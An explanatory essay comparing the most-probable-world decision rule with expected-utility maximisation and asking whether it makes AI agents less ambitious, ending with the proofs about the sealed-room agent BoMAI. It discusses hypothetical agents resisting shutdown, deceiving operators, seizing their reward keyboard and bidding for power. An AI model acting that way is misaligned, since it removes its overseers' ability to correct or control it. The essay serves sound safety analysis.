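# Acting on the most probable world instead of maximising expected utility, and what it does to an agent's ambition

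## What does it mean to act on the most probable world?

In standard decision theory, an agent choosing under uncertainty should maximise expected utility, which means considering every way the world might be and weighting each by its probability. A simpler rule is to find the single most probable world, treat it as the actual one, and do whatever is best there. This rule has attracted some interest in AI safety because an agent that ignores unlikely possibilities might also be less ambitious, seeking less influence, fewer resources or less certainty than an expected-utility maximiser with the same task. The main formal work concerns BoMAI, an AI agent designed by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, which plans with the most probable of its models of the world. Several different rules could be described as acting on the most probable world, and whether it is reasonable to expect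 less ambition depends on which one the agent follows.

### Acts, states and expected utility

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control, that settles whatever the agent is unsure about. An act and a state together fix an outcome: carrying an umbrella on a wet day leaves the walker dry. The agent attaches a probability p(s) to each state s, and these probabilities add up to 1. It also attaches a utility u(a, s) to the outcome of each act a in each state s, a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an act is then the sum, over all states, of probability times utility:

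EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian illustrate this with two charities. Charity A pays for a treatment that is certain to save one patient. Charity B spends the same money on an older drug for 1,000 people, which has a 1% chance of working against the new strain and saving them all, and otherwise saves nobody. If each life counts as one unit, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The 10 is a probability-weighted average, not a possible result of giving to B. A donor who maximises expected utility should therefore choose B, even though there is a 99% chance that the donation will save no one.

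The usual argument for such advice is that the policy does well in the long run, but Carlsmith and Balasubramanian concede that this is little help to someone who chooses only once, or whose failures are correlated (a drug that fails against the strain fails every time). Their own argument reaches long odds through a series of shorter ones. Suppose a donor prefers a coin flip to save five lives over saving one for certain, and also prefers a coin flip to save fifteen over saving five for certain. On the same grounds, the donor should prefer a gamble that saves fifteen lives only if two coin flips both succeed over saving one life for certain, although that gamble fails three times in four. Repeating this step leads to odds as long as Charity B's.

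### The most-probable-world rule

The alternative has two steps:

s* = the state s with the highest p(s)

a* = the act a with the highest u(a, s*)

The rule uses probabilities only in its first step, to pick out the most probable state. In the charity case, that is the state in which the drug fails. Charity A then saves one person and Charity B saves none, so the rule favours A, which makes it look like a rule for cautious people.

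Acting on the most probable world is not always cautious. Suppose a stallholder stocking up for tomorrow's fair can bring only ice cream (act A) or a mixed stock that sells in any weather (act B).

| | Sun (0.40) | Cloud (0.35) | Rain (0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A: ice cream only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Act B: mixed stock | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Sun is the most probable state, and in the sun ice cream yields 10 against 9, so an agent following the rule picks A. The agent gives up a certain 9 for an act that yields nothing with probability 0.60, to gain one extra unit in the sun. An expected-utility maximiser would bring only ice cream if the probability of sun were above 0.90, because only then does 10 × p(sun) exceed 9. The rule has no such threshold. With three states, a state can be the only one that counts when its probability is just over one third, and with a thousand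 states, when it is just over one in a thousand.

A small change in probability can also reverse the rule's choice. If 0.03 of probability moves from sun to cloud, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25. The expected utility of A falls only from 4 to 3.7, and a maximiser still chooses B, but the rule switches from A to B. If two states share the highest probability, the rule needs a tie-break. If two acts do equally well in s*, the rule ranks them equally, even if one is better in every other state.

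The rule is nonetheless exactly right for some problems. Engineers choosing between hypotheses from a noisy measurement use the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") rule, which picks the hypothesis with the highest probability after the evidence. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Hypothesis Testing*, show that this minimises the probability of error. Suppose the stallholder only had to guess the weather, for a prize of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The expected utility of each guess would equal the probability of the state guessed, so the two rules would agree. They can disagree when some mistakes are worse than others, or when an act like B does tolerably well whatever happens.

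### Three versions that can disagree

The rule stated so far is the state version. Each state is fully specified, so no uncertainty remains once the agent has picked one.

In the model version, the agent chooses among world-models. A world-model is a hypothesis about how likely each observation and reward is, given the history so far and the agent's action. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives each model a posterior probability. The model with the highest posterior probability is the MAP model. The MAP model may be probabilistic, and the agent still takes expectations inside it. BoMAI follows this version.

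People easily confuse both with another rule, under which an agent finds the most probable outcome of each act and chooses the act whose most probable outcome is best. Under this rule, the agent doesn't evaluate all the acts in a single world.

The stall example is enough to distinguish the three. Suppose there is also an act C, mostly ice cream with a few hot drinks, which pays 9.5 in sun, 2 in cloud and 1 in rain. Suppose too that the stallholder's probabilities come from two weather models. In the first, which has posterior probability 0.40, a front stays out at sea and sun is certain. In the second, which has posterior probability 0.60, the front arrives and brings cloud with probability 7/12 or rain with probability 5/12. The overall probabilities of sun, cloud and rain are still 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

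| | Expected utility | Utility in the most probable state (sun) | Expected utility in the MAP model (front arrives) | Act's own most probable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Act C | 4.75 | 9.5 | 1.58 | 9.5 |

The state version picks A, the model version picks B, and the comparison of each act's own most probable outcome picks C. Act A does badly in the last column because it yields nothing in cloud or rain, which together have probability 0.60. Act C yields something different in each kind of weather, so its most probable result is 9.5, with a probability of only 0.40. The model version agrees with expected utility only by luck. If the two posterior probabilities were swapped, it would choose ice cream only, at an expected utility of 6 against 9. Sun is the most probable state, but the most probable model excludes it, so the choice can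 depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

The model version resembles a familiar method in robotics, the "most likely state" approximation, which is described in MIT's lecture slides *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025). A robot that cannot observe its state directly keeps a probability for each state it might be in. Under this approximation, it picks the most likely state and does what would be best if it were certain of being in that state. The robot ignores its uncertainty about the present but still accounts for chance in its later movements. The slides call this a bad approximation because the robot acts the same way whether it is nearly certain of its state or very unsure.

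Yet acting on the most probable world is provably optimal for one important family of problems, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian systems, in which the dynamics are linear, losses grow with the square of the error and the noise follows a bell curve. To see why in a one-step case, suppose the agent must choose a number a as close as possible to an unknown x, with loss (a − x)². If its belief about x has mean m, the expected loss is (a − m)² plus the variance of x. The variance adds the same amount whatever the agent chooses, so the best choice is m, which on a bell curve is also the most probable value. The agent can therefore ignore the spread of its beliefs without doing any worse, but this doesn't carry over to the stallholder, whose payoffs lack the symmetry of squared loss.

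### The equivalence with a certain agent

The state version has a simple relation to the rule it is meant to replace. Let q be the beliefs of an agent that is certain of s*, so that q(s*) = 1 and q(s) = 0 for every other state. For this agent all the terms of the sum vanish except one:

EU under q = Σ q(s) × u(a, s) = u(a, s*)

This is the quantity that the state version maximises, so for fixed beliefs, an agent that follows the rule chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would if it were certain of s*. The stallholder with a 0.40 belief in sun stocks up as if sun were certain. The rule therefore does not make an agent maximise any less. If an agent certain of s* would go to great lengths there, so will this one, and any restraint has to come from what s* is like or from the absence of doubt. In the model version, the agent likewise chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would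 if it were certain of the MAP model and unsure only of what will happen within it.

The equivalence holds only for fixed beliefs, and so for one decision at a time. Suppose the morning sky is grey, and that grey mornings come before 30% of sunny days, 80% of cloudy ones and 90% of wet ones. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of sun, cloud and rain move to about 0.19, 0.45 and 0.36. Cloud is now the most probable state, so an agent that acts on the most probable world switches to the mixed stock. It can do this because it has kept its full set of probabilities. An agent that had been certain of sun could not switch, because it gave cloud and rain zero probability, and Bayes' rule leaves a zero probability at zero.

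### Where the rule has appeared

Decision analysis textbooks call the state version the maximum likelihood criterion. The name is a little misleading, because "likelihood" in statistics usually means the probability of the data given a hypothesis, while the criterion uses the probability of the state itself. Operations research notes from Tamkang University call it the "most likely future criterion". Under it, the decision-maker replaces an uncertain quantity with its most probable value and proceeds as if that value were known. The notes describe the criterion as inadequate when there are many possible values, each with a small probability, or when several values tie for the highest probability.

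Psychologists studied the idea as a shortcut that people might use. In *Efficient Decision Heuristics* (1980), Warren Thorngate simulated ten simple choice rules on randomly generated decisions with two, four or eight alternatives and as many outcomes. Most of the rules regularly chose the alternative with the highest expected value and almost never chose the one with the lowest. One of the ten, the "most likely" heuristic, compares each gamble's own most probable payoff, so it matches the choice of act C above, not the state version.

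Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, repeated the exercise and reported figures for this heuristic. They found that Thorngate's method of generating probabilities made a gamble's outcomes nearly equally likely, especially when there were many outcomes, so they added a condition with more uneven probabilities. For comparison, the table includes the "equiprobable" heuristic, which ignores probabilities and picks the gamble with the highest average payoff.

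| How often the heuristic found the best gamble | 2 gambles | 4 gambles | 8 gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely, Thorngate's probabilities | 78% | 64% | 48% |
| Most likely, more uneven probabilities | 86% | 75% | 62% |
| Equiprobable, Thorngate's probabilities | 84% | 76% | 65% |
| Equiprobable, more uneven probabilities | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| Random choice | 50% | 25% | 13% |

With uneven probabilities, the "most likely" heuristic was the most accurate shortcut in the test, even though it looks at only one payoff per gamble. It captured about 93% of the gain in expected value that full calculation offers over random choice, and it needed an average of 114 elementary mental steps, against 145 for full calculation. But Johnson and Payne drew every payoff from the range 0 to 1,000, independently of its probability. The test therefore excluded rare outcomes with enormous stakes, where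 one would most expect the heuristic to fail.

The heuristic poorly predicts what people choose. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006) illustrate it with a choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and 3,000 for certain. The most probable result of the gamble is 4,000, so the heuristic selects the gamble, but 80% of the people in the original experiment took the certain 3,000. Across three collections of such problems, 160 in all, it predicted the majority's choice roughly as well as chance or worse.

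In artificial intelligence, the idea arose from a different need, to reason about decisions without numbers. Boutilier (1994), in *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory*, built a logic for stating which situations are preferable and which are normal. Without numbers, an agent cannot compute expected utility and needs another criterion. Perny (2013) groups this work with other proposals that compare two acts by their consequences in the most plausible states. These proposals are attractive because they need no common scale for plausibility and preference, whereas expected utility has to trade one against the other. Specialists in this field did not regard the approach as a source of restraint. Fargier's survey of such criteria, *Qualitative Decision Rules Under Uncertainty*, finds some of them "too adventurous" because they focus on the most plausible states.

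## Why might such an agent be less ambitious?

The hope of restraint begins with a complaint about expected-utility maximisers, which is that improbable states have too much influence on what they do. However small its probability, a state still contributes to the sum. It can decide the agent's choice if the stakes in it are large enough, or if the available acts do equally well everywhere else. An agent that ignores every state but the most probable one would not have this trouble. The argument runs as follows:

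1. An expected-utility maximiser may take extreme steps to raise an already high chance of success, to chase a tiny chance of a vast payoff, or to insure against an unlikely threat.
2. Each of these motives depends on improbable states.
3. An agent that follows the most-probable-world rule gives those states no weight.
4. Such an agent therefore lacks these motives, and will be less ambitious.

Nobody appears to have published this argument as a case for building an AI on the state version. The explicit proposal is Michael Cohen's BoMAI, which follows the model version and which he put up for criticism in the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The closest idea to the state version on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, is in *Against Expected Utility*, which considers choosing the policy with the highest median outcome. That rule also ignores very small risks, but a median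 depends on the whole range of outcomes and not on a single state. We therefore have to work out how the state version would behave from its definition.

An agent that follows the rule lacks the three motives. But to conclude that it will be less ambitious, we also have to assume that an agent with no reason to go on will stop, that extra power brings no benefit in the most probable world, and that the improbable states it ignores would not also have given it reasons for restraint.

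### A cauldron that is already full

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates the drive for ever more certainty with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom goes on fetching water after the cauldron is full. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program which looks for the action with the highest expected score, where the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to push the probability a little higher, since there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. It does this even though its goal seems modest, with no extra score for a second cauldron or for additional pails.

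Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full at the end of the day and 0 if it isn't. The broom has filled it, and the only remaining doubt is whether it leaks.

| | No leak (0.999) | Leak (0.001) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Keep guarding | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An expected-utility maximiser keeps guarding the cauldron because doing so gains 0.001 and nothing in the score counts against it. An agent that acts on the most probable world considers only the state with no leak, where guarding and stopping both score 1, so it has no reason to prefer either. Every other act that leaves the cauldron full in that state also scores 1, including building a reservoir on the roof. If a thousand acts tie and the agent picks one at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of stopping.

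The agent therefore needs something to break the tie in favour of stopping, such as a small penalty for acting. If guarding carries a penalty of c, it scores 1 − c in the most probable state and stopping scores 1, so the agent stops however small c is, even if it is one in a million. An expected-utility maximiser stops only if c is more than 0.001. This is an advantage of the rule, because a designer who wants the broom to stop doesn't have to get the size of the penalty right.

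The same feature makes the agent careless. When there are two possible states, it treats the task as done whenever the probability that it is done is above one half. If the probability of a leak were 0.4, the agent would still act as if there were no leak, and the same tiny penalty would still make it stop. An expected-utility maximiser facing a penalty of one millionth would check for the leak, as most people would want it to.

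The other candidate is a default to inaction, where the agent does nothing unless some act would do better in the most probable state. *Defining a limited satisficer*, a LessWrong discussion, describes a more flexible version for satisficers, which look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. A "well-behaved" satisficer considers its options in order of increasing effort and harm to others. An agent following the most-probable-world rule could use the same ordering to break ties.

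Someone then has to define effort and harm, and the agent's restraint depends on how well they are defined. A broom that counts trips to the well as effort, but doesn't count water on the floor as harm, might prefer one flood to twenty careful trips. Soares treats not trying too hard ("mild optimization"), avoiding absurd strategies ("conservatism") and avoiding large unanticipated consequences ("impact measures") as separate open research problems. An agent that ignores improbable states still has to solve the last problem, because many side effects, such as water on the workshop floor, are probable.

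### Ties and dominated acts

One act weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If acting doesn't itself lower the score, guarding the cauldron weakly dominates stopping. Decision theorists usually consider it a mistake to choose a weakly dominated act. Mickey still wants the broom to stop, but only because the score leaves out his interest in a dry floor.

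In other cases, ignoring less probable states benefits neither the agent nor anyone else. Soares borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot has to fetch milk from a supermarket and one path is much safer than the other. A robot that maximises the probability of returning with the milk takes the safer path, because it can't fetch the milk if it is destroyed. Suppose the two paths are equally long, and there is a 20% chance that a lorry will crush the robot on one of them. In the most probable state there is no lorry and the robot can bring the milk home by either path, so an agent following the rule may take either. A default to inaction doesn't help, because the robot has to take one of the paths to fetch the milk.

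Breaking ties by expected utility makes the robot take the safer path. But if guarding carries no penalty, it also sends the broom back to the cauldron, because guarding has the higher expected utility. The designer can make the broom stop and the robot still avoid the lorry by penalising effort and using expected utility only for the ties that remain. This works as long as the robot's two paths carry exactly the same penalty. If the safer path takes a second longer and time is penalised at all, the robot takes the dangerous one.

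### Pascal's mugging

The broom's score can never exceed 1, so a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can't sway it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* describes the extreme case for an agent without such a limit. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The number in the threat, with one more arrow, is vastly larger still.

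The threat is very improbable, but Yudkowsky argues that its probability cannot shrink as fast as the threat grows. A common formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a prior probability of about 2 to the power of −k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so making the threat bigger hardly makes it less probable. Even with much smaller numbers, a threat to 10³⁰ people with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ means an expected loss of ten billion lives, compared with a payment of five dollars. A maximiser that values each life equally, and believes that paying would avert the threat, should pay.

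One reader objected that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, in which case the two possibilities would cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. With stakes this large, the two probabilities would have to be exactly equal to cancel out, because even a tiny difference would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Yudkowsky expects a person to dismiss the mugger, "planning according to the dominant mainline probability" that this is a philosopher after some money. This informally states the most-probable-world rule. He does not propose it as a solution, and says he has no satisfactory one. But an AI built on the rule would keep the five dollars, because in the most probable state the mugger has no magic powers.

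It would also keep them if the threat were 40% likely to be real and the alternative were a single state with probability 60%, so the rule differs from ignoring probabilities below some small threshold. The rule also rejects long shots that aren't muggings, such as the one offered by Charity B, however many lives it might save. *On expected utility, part 2* defends such gambles, arguing that the upside can be worth a likely loss.

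Capping the utility of any outcome is a more familiar defence against the mugger, but it doesn't help with the broom, whose score is already capped. The most-probable-world rule removes both motives, which is probably the best argument for it.

### Unlikely threats

The same reasoning applies to insurance. Suppose a threat will destroy something worth 1 with probability q, and the agent can pay to remove it. An expected-utility maximiser will pay up to q. With only two states, an agent that acts on the most probable world pays nothing if q is below one half.

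In AI safety, the most important threat an agent might guard against is often its own operators. Soares points out that a broom trying to raise its expected score has an incentive to stop Mickey from shutting it down, because shutdown would lower the score. An agent that acts on the most probable world lacks this incentive if a shutdown attempt is improbable, so it would have no reason to copy itself elsewhere or deceive anyone about its intentions as a precaution.

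But this makes the agent indifferent to the off switch, and a designer usually wants more. Soares describes another attempt to produce indifference, using an objective that always assigns the same expected utility to the button being on or off. This is equivalent to setting the probability of a press to 0. The agent won't tamper with the button, but it is willing to approve an update that deletes the code for responding to it, or to build other agents that ignore it. Under the state version, an agent that finds a press improbable also acts as if the probability were 0, so it is likely to be just as careless.

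An agent following the rule ignores an unlikely threat, but as soon as the threat becomes probable, it acts as if the loss were certain. At q = 0.6, it will sacrifice up to 1 for protection, while an expected-utility maximiser will sacrifice only up to 0.6. As the water rises and Mickey becomes more likely than not to reach for the button, the broom goes from ignoring him to resisting him harder than a maximiser would (if resistance would work in the most probable state).

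### When power is useful in the most probable world

An agent can want power without any of these motives. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who developed the idea, expect intelligent agents to want to survive, keep their present goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent that only wants to calculate digits of π. It would benefit from having more computers and from getting rid of anyone who might interfere. If more computers mean more digits in the most probable world, and the agent can obtain them there with little sacrifice, an agent following the rule will obtain them without having to pursue an unlikely payoff.

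*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) states the thesis mathematically. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proves that in many environments the best course of action for most reward functions is to seek power. The environments are Markov decision processes, in which the agent can see its current state and the probability of each next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. The tendency comes from symmetries that often arise where someone can shut the agent down or destroy it.

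An agent can favour staying on even when it faces no uncertainty. Suppose it can accept being switched off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four outcomes highest, staying on is the better choice for three goals out of four. Because the agent knows what each choice will lead to, it has no improbable states to ignore, so the most-probable-world rule doesn't change its choice.

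The theorem concerns agents that act optimally, and the paper makes no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale. Philosophers have also disputed the broader thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Whether pursuing it is rational depends on how much time and effort it would take, how likely the attempt is to fail, and what else the agent could do. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to improve itself or hoard resources.

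Gallow then supposes that nature picks an agent's desires at random, with no bias towards any outcome and no connection between how much the agent wants one outcome and how much it wants another. Given any two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more acts, some biases appear. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to keep more choices open for later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the biases he does find are at best weak support for the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

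Much of the disagreement is about what the agent can care about. Gallow observes that in many formal studies, different acts can lead to the same outcome, and the agent is indifferent to how it got there. He thinks real agents can also care about the steps. An agent that loves calculating π might prefer not to take time off to acquire more computers, even if doing so meant it could calculate more digits in the end. For an AI trained to care about results, the assumption that it is indifferent to the steps may be closer to the truth.

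The rule removes one of Gallow's biases, the one towards leaving less to chance. When desires are random, the agent's utility for a certain outcome is a single random draw, while its expected utility for a gamble is a weighted average of several. Averages vary less, so a gamble is less often the best or the worst act available. Suppose the agent has three acts, one with a certain outcome and two gambles between two almost equally probable outcomes, and its utilities are drawn from a bell curve. An expected-utility maximiser then ranks the certain act best about 37% of the time and each gamble best about 32%. An agent following the state version judges each act by one outcome, and so by a single draw, and ranks each best a third of the time.

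This reduces the pull towards certainty only slightly, and the reduction almost vanishes when the gamble is as lopsided as the broom's, where one outcome has probability 0.999. The bias towards keeping choices open remains, because an agent can foresee in the most probable state that it will make good use of them.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) explains that an ordinary reinforcement learner, an agent that acts to maximise a reward signal, has an incentive to gain arbitrary power and take control of its own reward if it can make such a plan likely to succeed. The paper's agent, BoMAI, is meant to avoid this incentive by working in a sealed room, rather than by neglecting improbable worlds. By the time any plan could give it power outside, the door has opened, the episode is over and its rewards for that episode are fixed. BoMAI therefore has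 no reason to seek outside power, as long as its chosen world-model also represents that power as useless. If the most probable model represented outside power as useful, choosing that model would make BoMAI ambitious.

### When doubt was holding the agent back

Ignoring improbable states can also remove an agent's reasons for caution. Suppose a bid for power is worth 1 to an agent if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while leaving things as they are is worth 0.8.

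| | Bid would succeed (0.6) | Bid would fail (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for power | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Keep the status quo | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser declines, because bidding has an expected utility of 0.6 and declining gives 0.8. An agent following the rule considers only the state in which the bid would succeed, compares 1 with 0.8, and bids. The policy with the highest median outcome, as *Against Expected Utility* describes it, would also bid here, because the median result of the bid is 1. The small penalty for acting that stopped the broom would not stop this agent, because the penalty would have to be more than 0.2.

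More generally, let p be the probability that the bid succeeds and v the value of the status quo, between 0 and 1. An expected-utility maximiser makes the bid if p is greater than v. An agent following the rule makes it if p is greater than one half, whatever v is. If the status quo is poor, say v = 0.3, the rule makes the agent more restrained, because a maximiser would gamble on a 40% chance of success and an agent following the rule would not. If the status quo is good, the rule makes the agent bolder, which is a problem because designers might hope to keep an AI cooperative by giving it something to lose. A maximiser with v = 0.8 will not rebel unless its chance of success is above 80%, while an agent following the rule needs only a little over 50%.

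Uncertainty can make even a maximiser less ambitious. Suppose a broom told to fill a cauldron is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full. It could seize the whole workshop to protect the cauldron, but that plan would leave the cauldron full only 99% of the time. A maximiser would reject the plan because it lowers the probability of success. An agent that acts on the most probable world expects a full cauldron either way, so it is indifferent between seizing the workshop and stopping. Any small benefit from having the workshop in that world would lead it to choose the plan.

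An agent following the rule also ignores how bad failure would be. If failure were worth −100 instead of 0, the expected utility of a bid for power would fall from 0.6 to −39.4, but the agent would still make the bid.

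## What has been proved about an agent that plans with its most probable world-model?

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proved general theorems about BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that plans with its most probable world-model. Their paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* extended it a year later. Under two assumptions, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. It also probably ends up planning with a world-model in which influencing the outside world earns no reward, which is the sense in which it is "unambitious".

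### AIXI, the agent BoMAI comes from

BoMAI is a modification of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward. It gives every computable world-model some prior probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the Bayes mixture, the average of all the models weighted by their posterior probabilities. No computer could run AIXI, but it is defined precisely enough that we can prove things about it.

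Like other reinforcement learners, AIXI has an incentive to take control of its own reward. Suppose a person rewards it by pressing keys on a computer. In one of AIXI's models, its reward depends on which key the person presses. This model is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs, and AIXI would then seize the keyboard if it could. Better learning wouldn't prevent this, because the model behind the plan is already correct.

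BoMAI uses AIXI's enormous class of models, but it maximises reward for one episode at a time, works in a sealed room, plans with a single model and leaves exploration to a human. Its prior also penalises models for the memory they use.

### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door, and a human operator sits inside. BoMAI's actions are short texts that appear on a screen. The operator types a reply, which is BoMAI's observation, and a reward between 0 and 1. An operator might ask for a cancer research proposal and reward it according to how promising it looks. The operator is there to judge the answers, not for safety. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that scores research proposals.

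An episode has a fixed number of steps. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but the episode then ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door locks again.

No information should leave the room while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues sketch a design that might achieve this. A glass box sits inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between each layer, and a Faraday cage blocks electromagnetic signals. The operator "types" by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the setup. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford such a room.

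The room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI has to learn its world-model, which could be wrong about this. The proof therefore has to show what kind of model BoMAI will choose.

### How BoMAI chooses a model and a plan

BoMAI starts with a prior probability w(ν) for each world-model ν. Before each episode, it looks back over the history h of all its actions, observations and rewards, and works out the posterior probability of each model:

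w(ν | h) = w(ν) × P(h | ν) / Σ w(ν′) × P(h | ν′)

Here P(h | ν) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions, and the sum runs over all the models. BoMAI then makes two choices:

ν̂ = the model ν with the highest w(ν | h)

π* = the policy π with the highest V(π, ν̂)

V(π, ν̂) is the expected total reward for the coming episode if BoMAI followed policy π and ν̂ were true. A policy gives an action for every history that might arise, so BoMAI can still react to what the operator types. But it keeps the same model until the episode ends, even if another model becomes more probable.

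Suppose each episode consists of one answer, and there are only two models. In model A (prior probability 0.9), short answers earn a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise 0. In model B (prior probability 0.1), they earn 1 nine times in ten and otherwise 0. Long answers always earn 0.7 in both models. BoMAI starts with model A and gives long answers, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. If someone else then gives four short answers and each earns 1, the odds of B against A rise from 1/9 to 1.8⁴/9, or about 1.17. Model B is now the MAP model, with a posterior probability of 0.54, and BoMAI switches to short answers as if B were certain.

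### Why a human does the exploring

Without that outside help, BoMAI would never have given a short answer or learned that short answers are better. Hutter (2009) had warned in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that an agent often explores too little if it simply follows the policy that is best under its chosen model.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that letting an agent try things for itself, the obvious remedy, can be fatal. Their main theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment they eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation they are in. It assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, such an agent will, with probability 1,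 either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain button a hundred times and gained nothing. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the next press. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to press the button again, and the same argument applies after every press. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has at most a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand presses. In the discussion below *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that a curious agent would have to try killing everyone, in case that turned out to be a cheat code.

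AIXI avoids this fate because it is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns 0.5, while another earns nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile, because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will ever come falls to 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth giving up a certain 0.5. It is sensible for the agent to stop trying the second action, but it may then never discover that this action has become the better one.

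BoMAI hands the problem to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. In some episodes, the mentor chooses all of BoMAI's actions, so exploration is as safe as the mentor is. BoMAI has prior probabilities for the policies that the mentor might be following, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. Before each episode, it calculates its expected information gain, IG, which is how far it expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor to move if the mentor takes over. The distance moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all hypotheses of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old. The mentor then takes over with probability

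p = min(1, η × IG)

where η is a positive constant that the designer sets. If BoMAI is evenly divided between two hypotheses, and an episode with the mentor would settle the matter, IG is ln 2, or about 0.69. With η = 1, the mentor takes over with probability 0.69. If BoMAI is already 99% sure of one hypothesis, IG is only about 0.056, and the mentor takes over about one time in eighteen.

### Learning to do without the mentor

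All the proofs about what BoMAI learns rely on the Prior Support assumption, that its prior gives positive probability to the true environment, μ, and to the mentor's true policy, πʰ. To be reasonably confident of this, a designer has to include a vast range of hypotheses in the prior, such as all computable ones. This is why BoMAI, like AIXI, could not run on a real computer. The prior must also have finite entropy, which means BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty.

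The Limited Exploration theorem puts a bound on how much BoMAI needs the mentor. If pᵢ is the exploration probability in episode i and Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, then

E[Σ pᵢ²] ≤ η × Ent(w) / (w(μ) × w(πʰ)) < ∞

The mentor takes over with probability p, so the expected information gain from an episode is at least p × IG. Since p is at most η × IG, that gain is at least p²/η. Over its whole life, BoMAI cannot expect to gain more information than it lacked at the start, which is Ent(w), so the expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most η × Ent(w). This expectation uses BoMAI's prior beliefs. Under the true environment μ and the true mentor policy πʰ, it could be larger by a factor of at most 1/(w(μ) × w(πʰ)).

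It follows that p falls to 0 with probability 1, although this may take a very long time. If η is 1, the entropy is 100, and the true environment and mentor have a joint prior probability of one in a million, the bound is 100 million. This would allow 10 billion episodes in which the mentor has a 10% chance of taking over. The mentor might also never be able to retire completely. If p fell as 1/i, the squares would have a finite sum, but the expected number of episodes with the mentor would still be infinite.

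Two more theorems concern the accuracy of the MAP model. With probability 1, its predictions approach the truth both for what would happen if the mentor controlled the episode and for what would happen if BoMAI did:

max | P(e | μ, πʰ) − P(e | ν̂, πʰ) | → 0

max | P(e | μ, π*) − P(e | ν̂, π*) | → 0

Each maximum is over every possible course of events e in the next episode.

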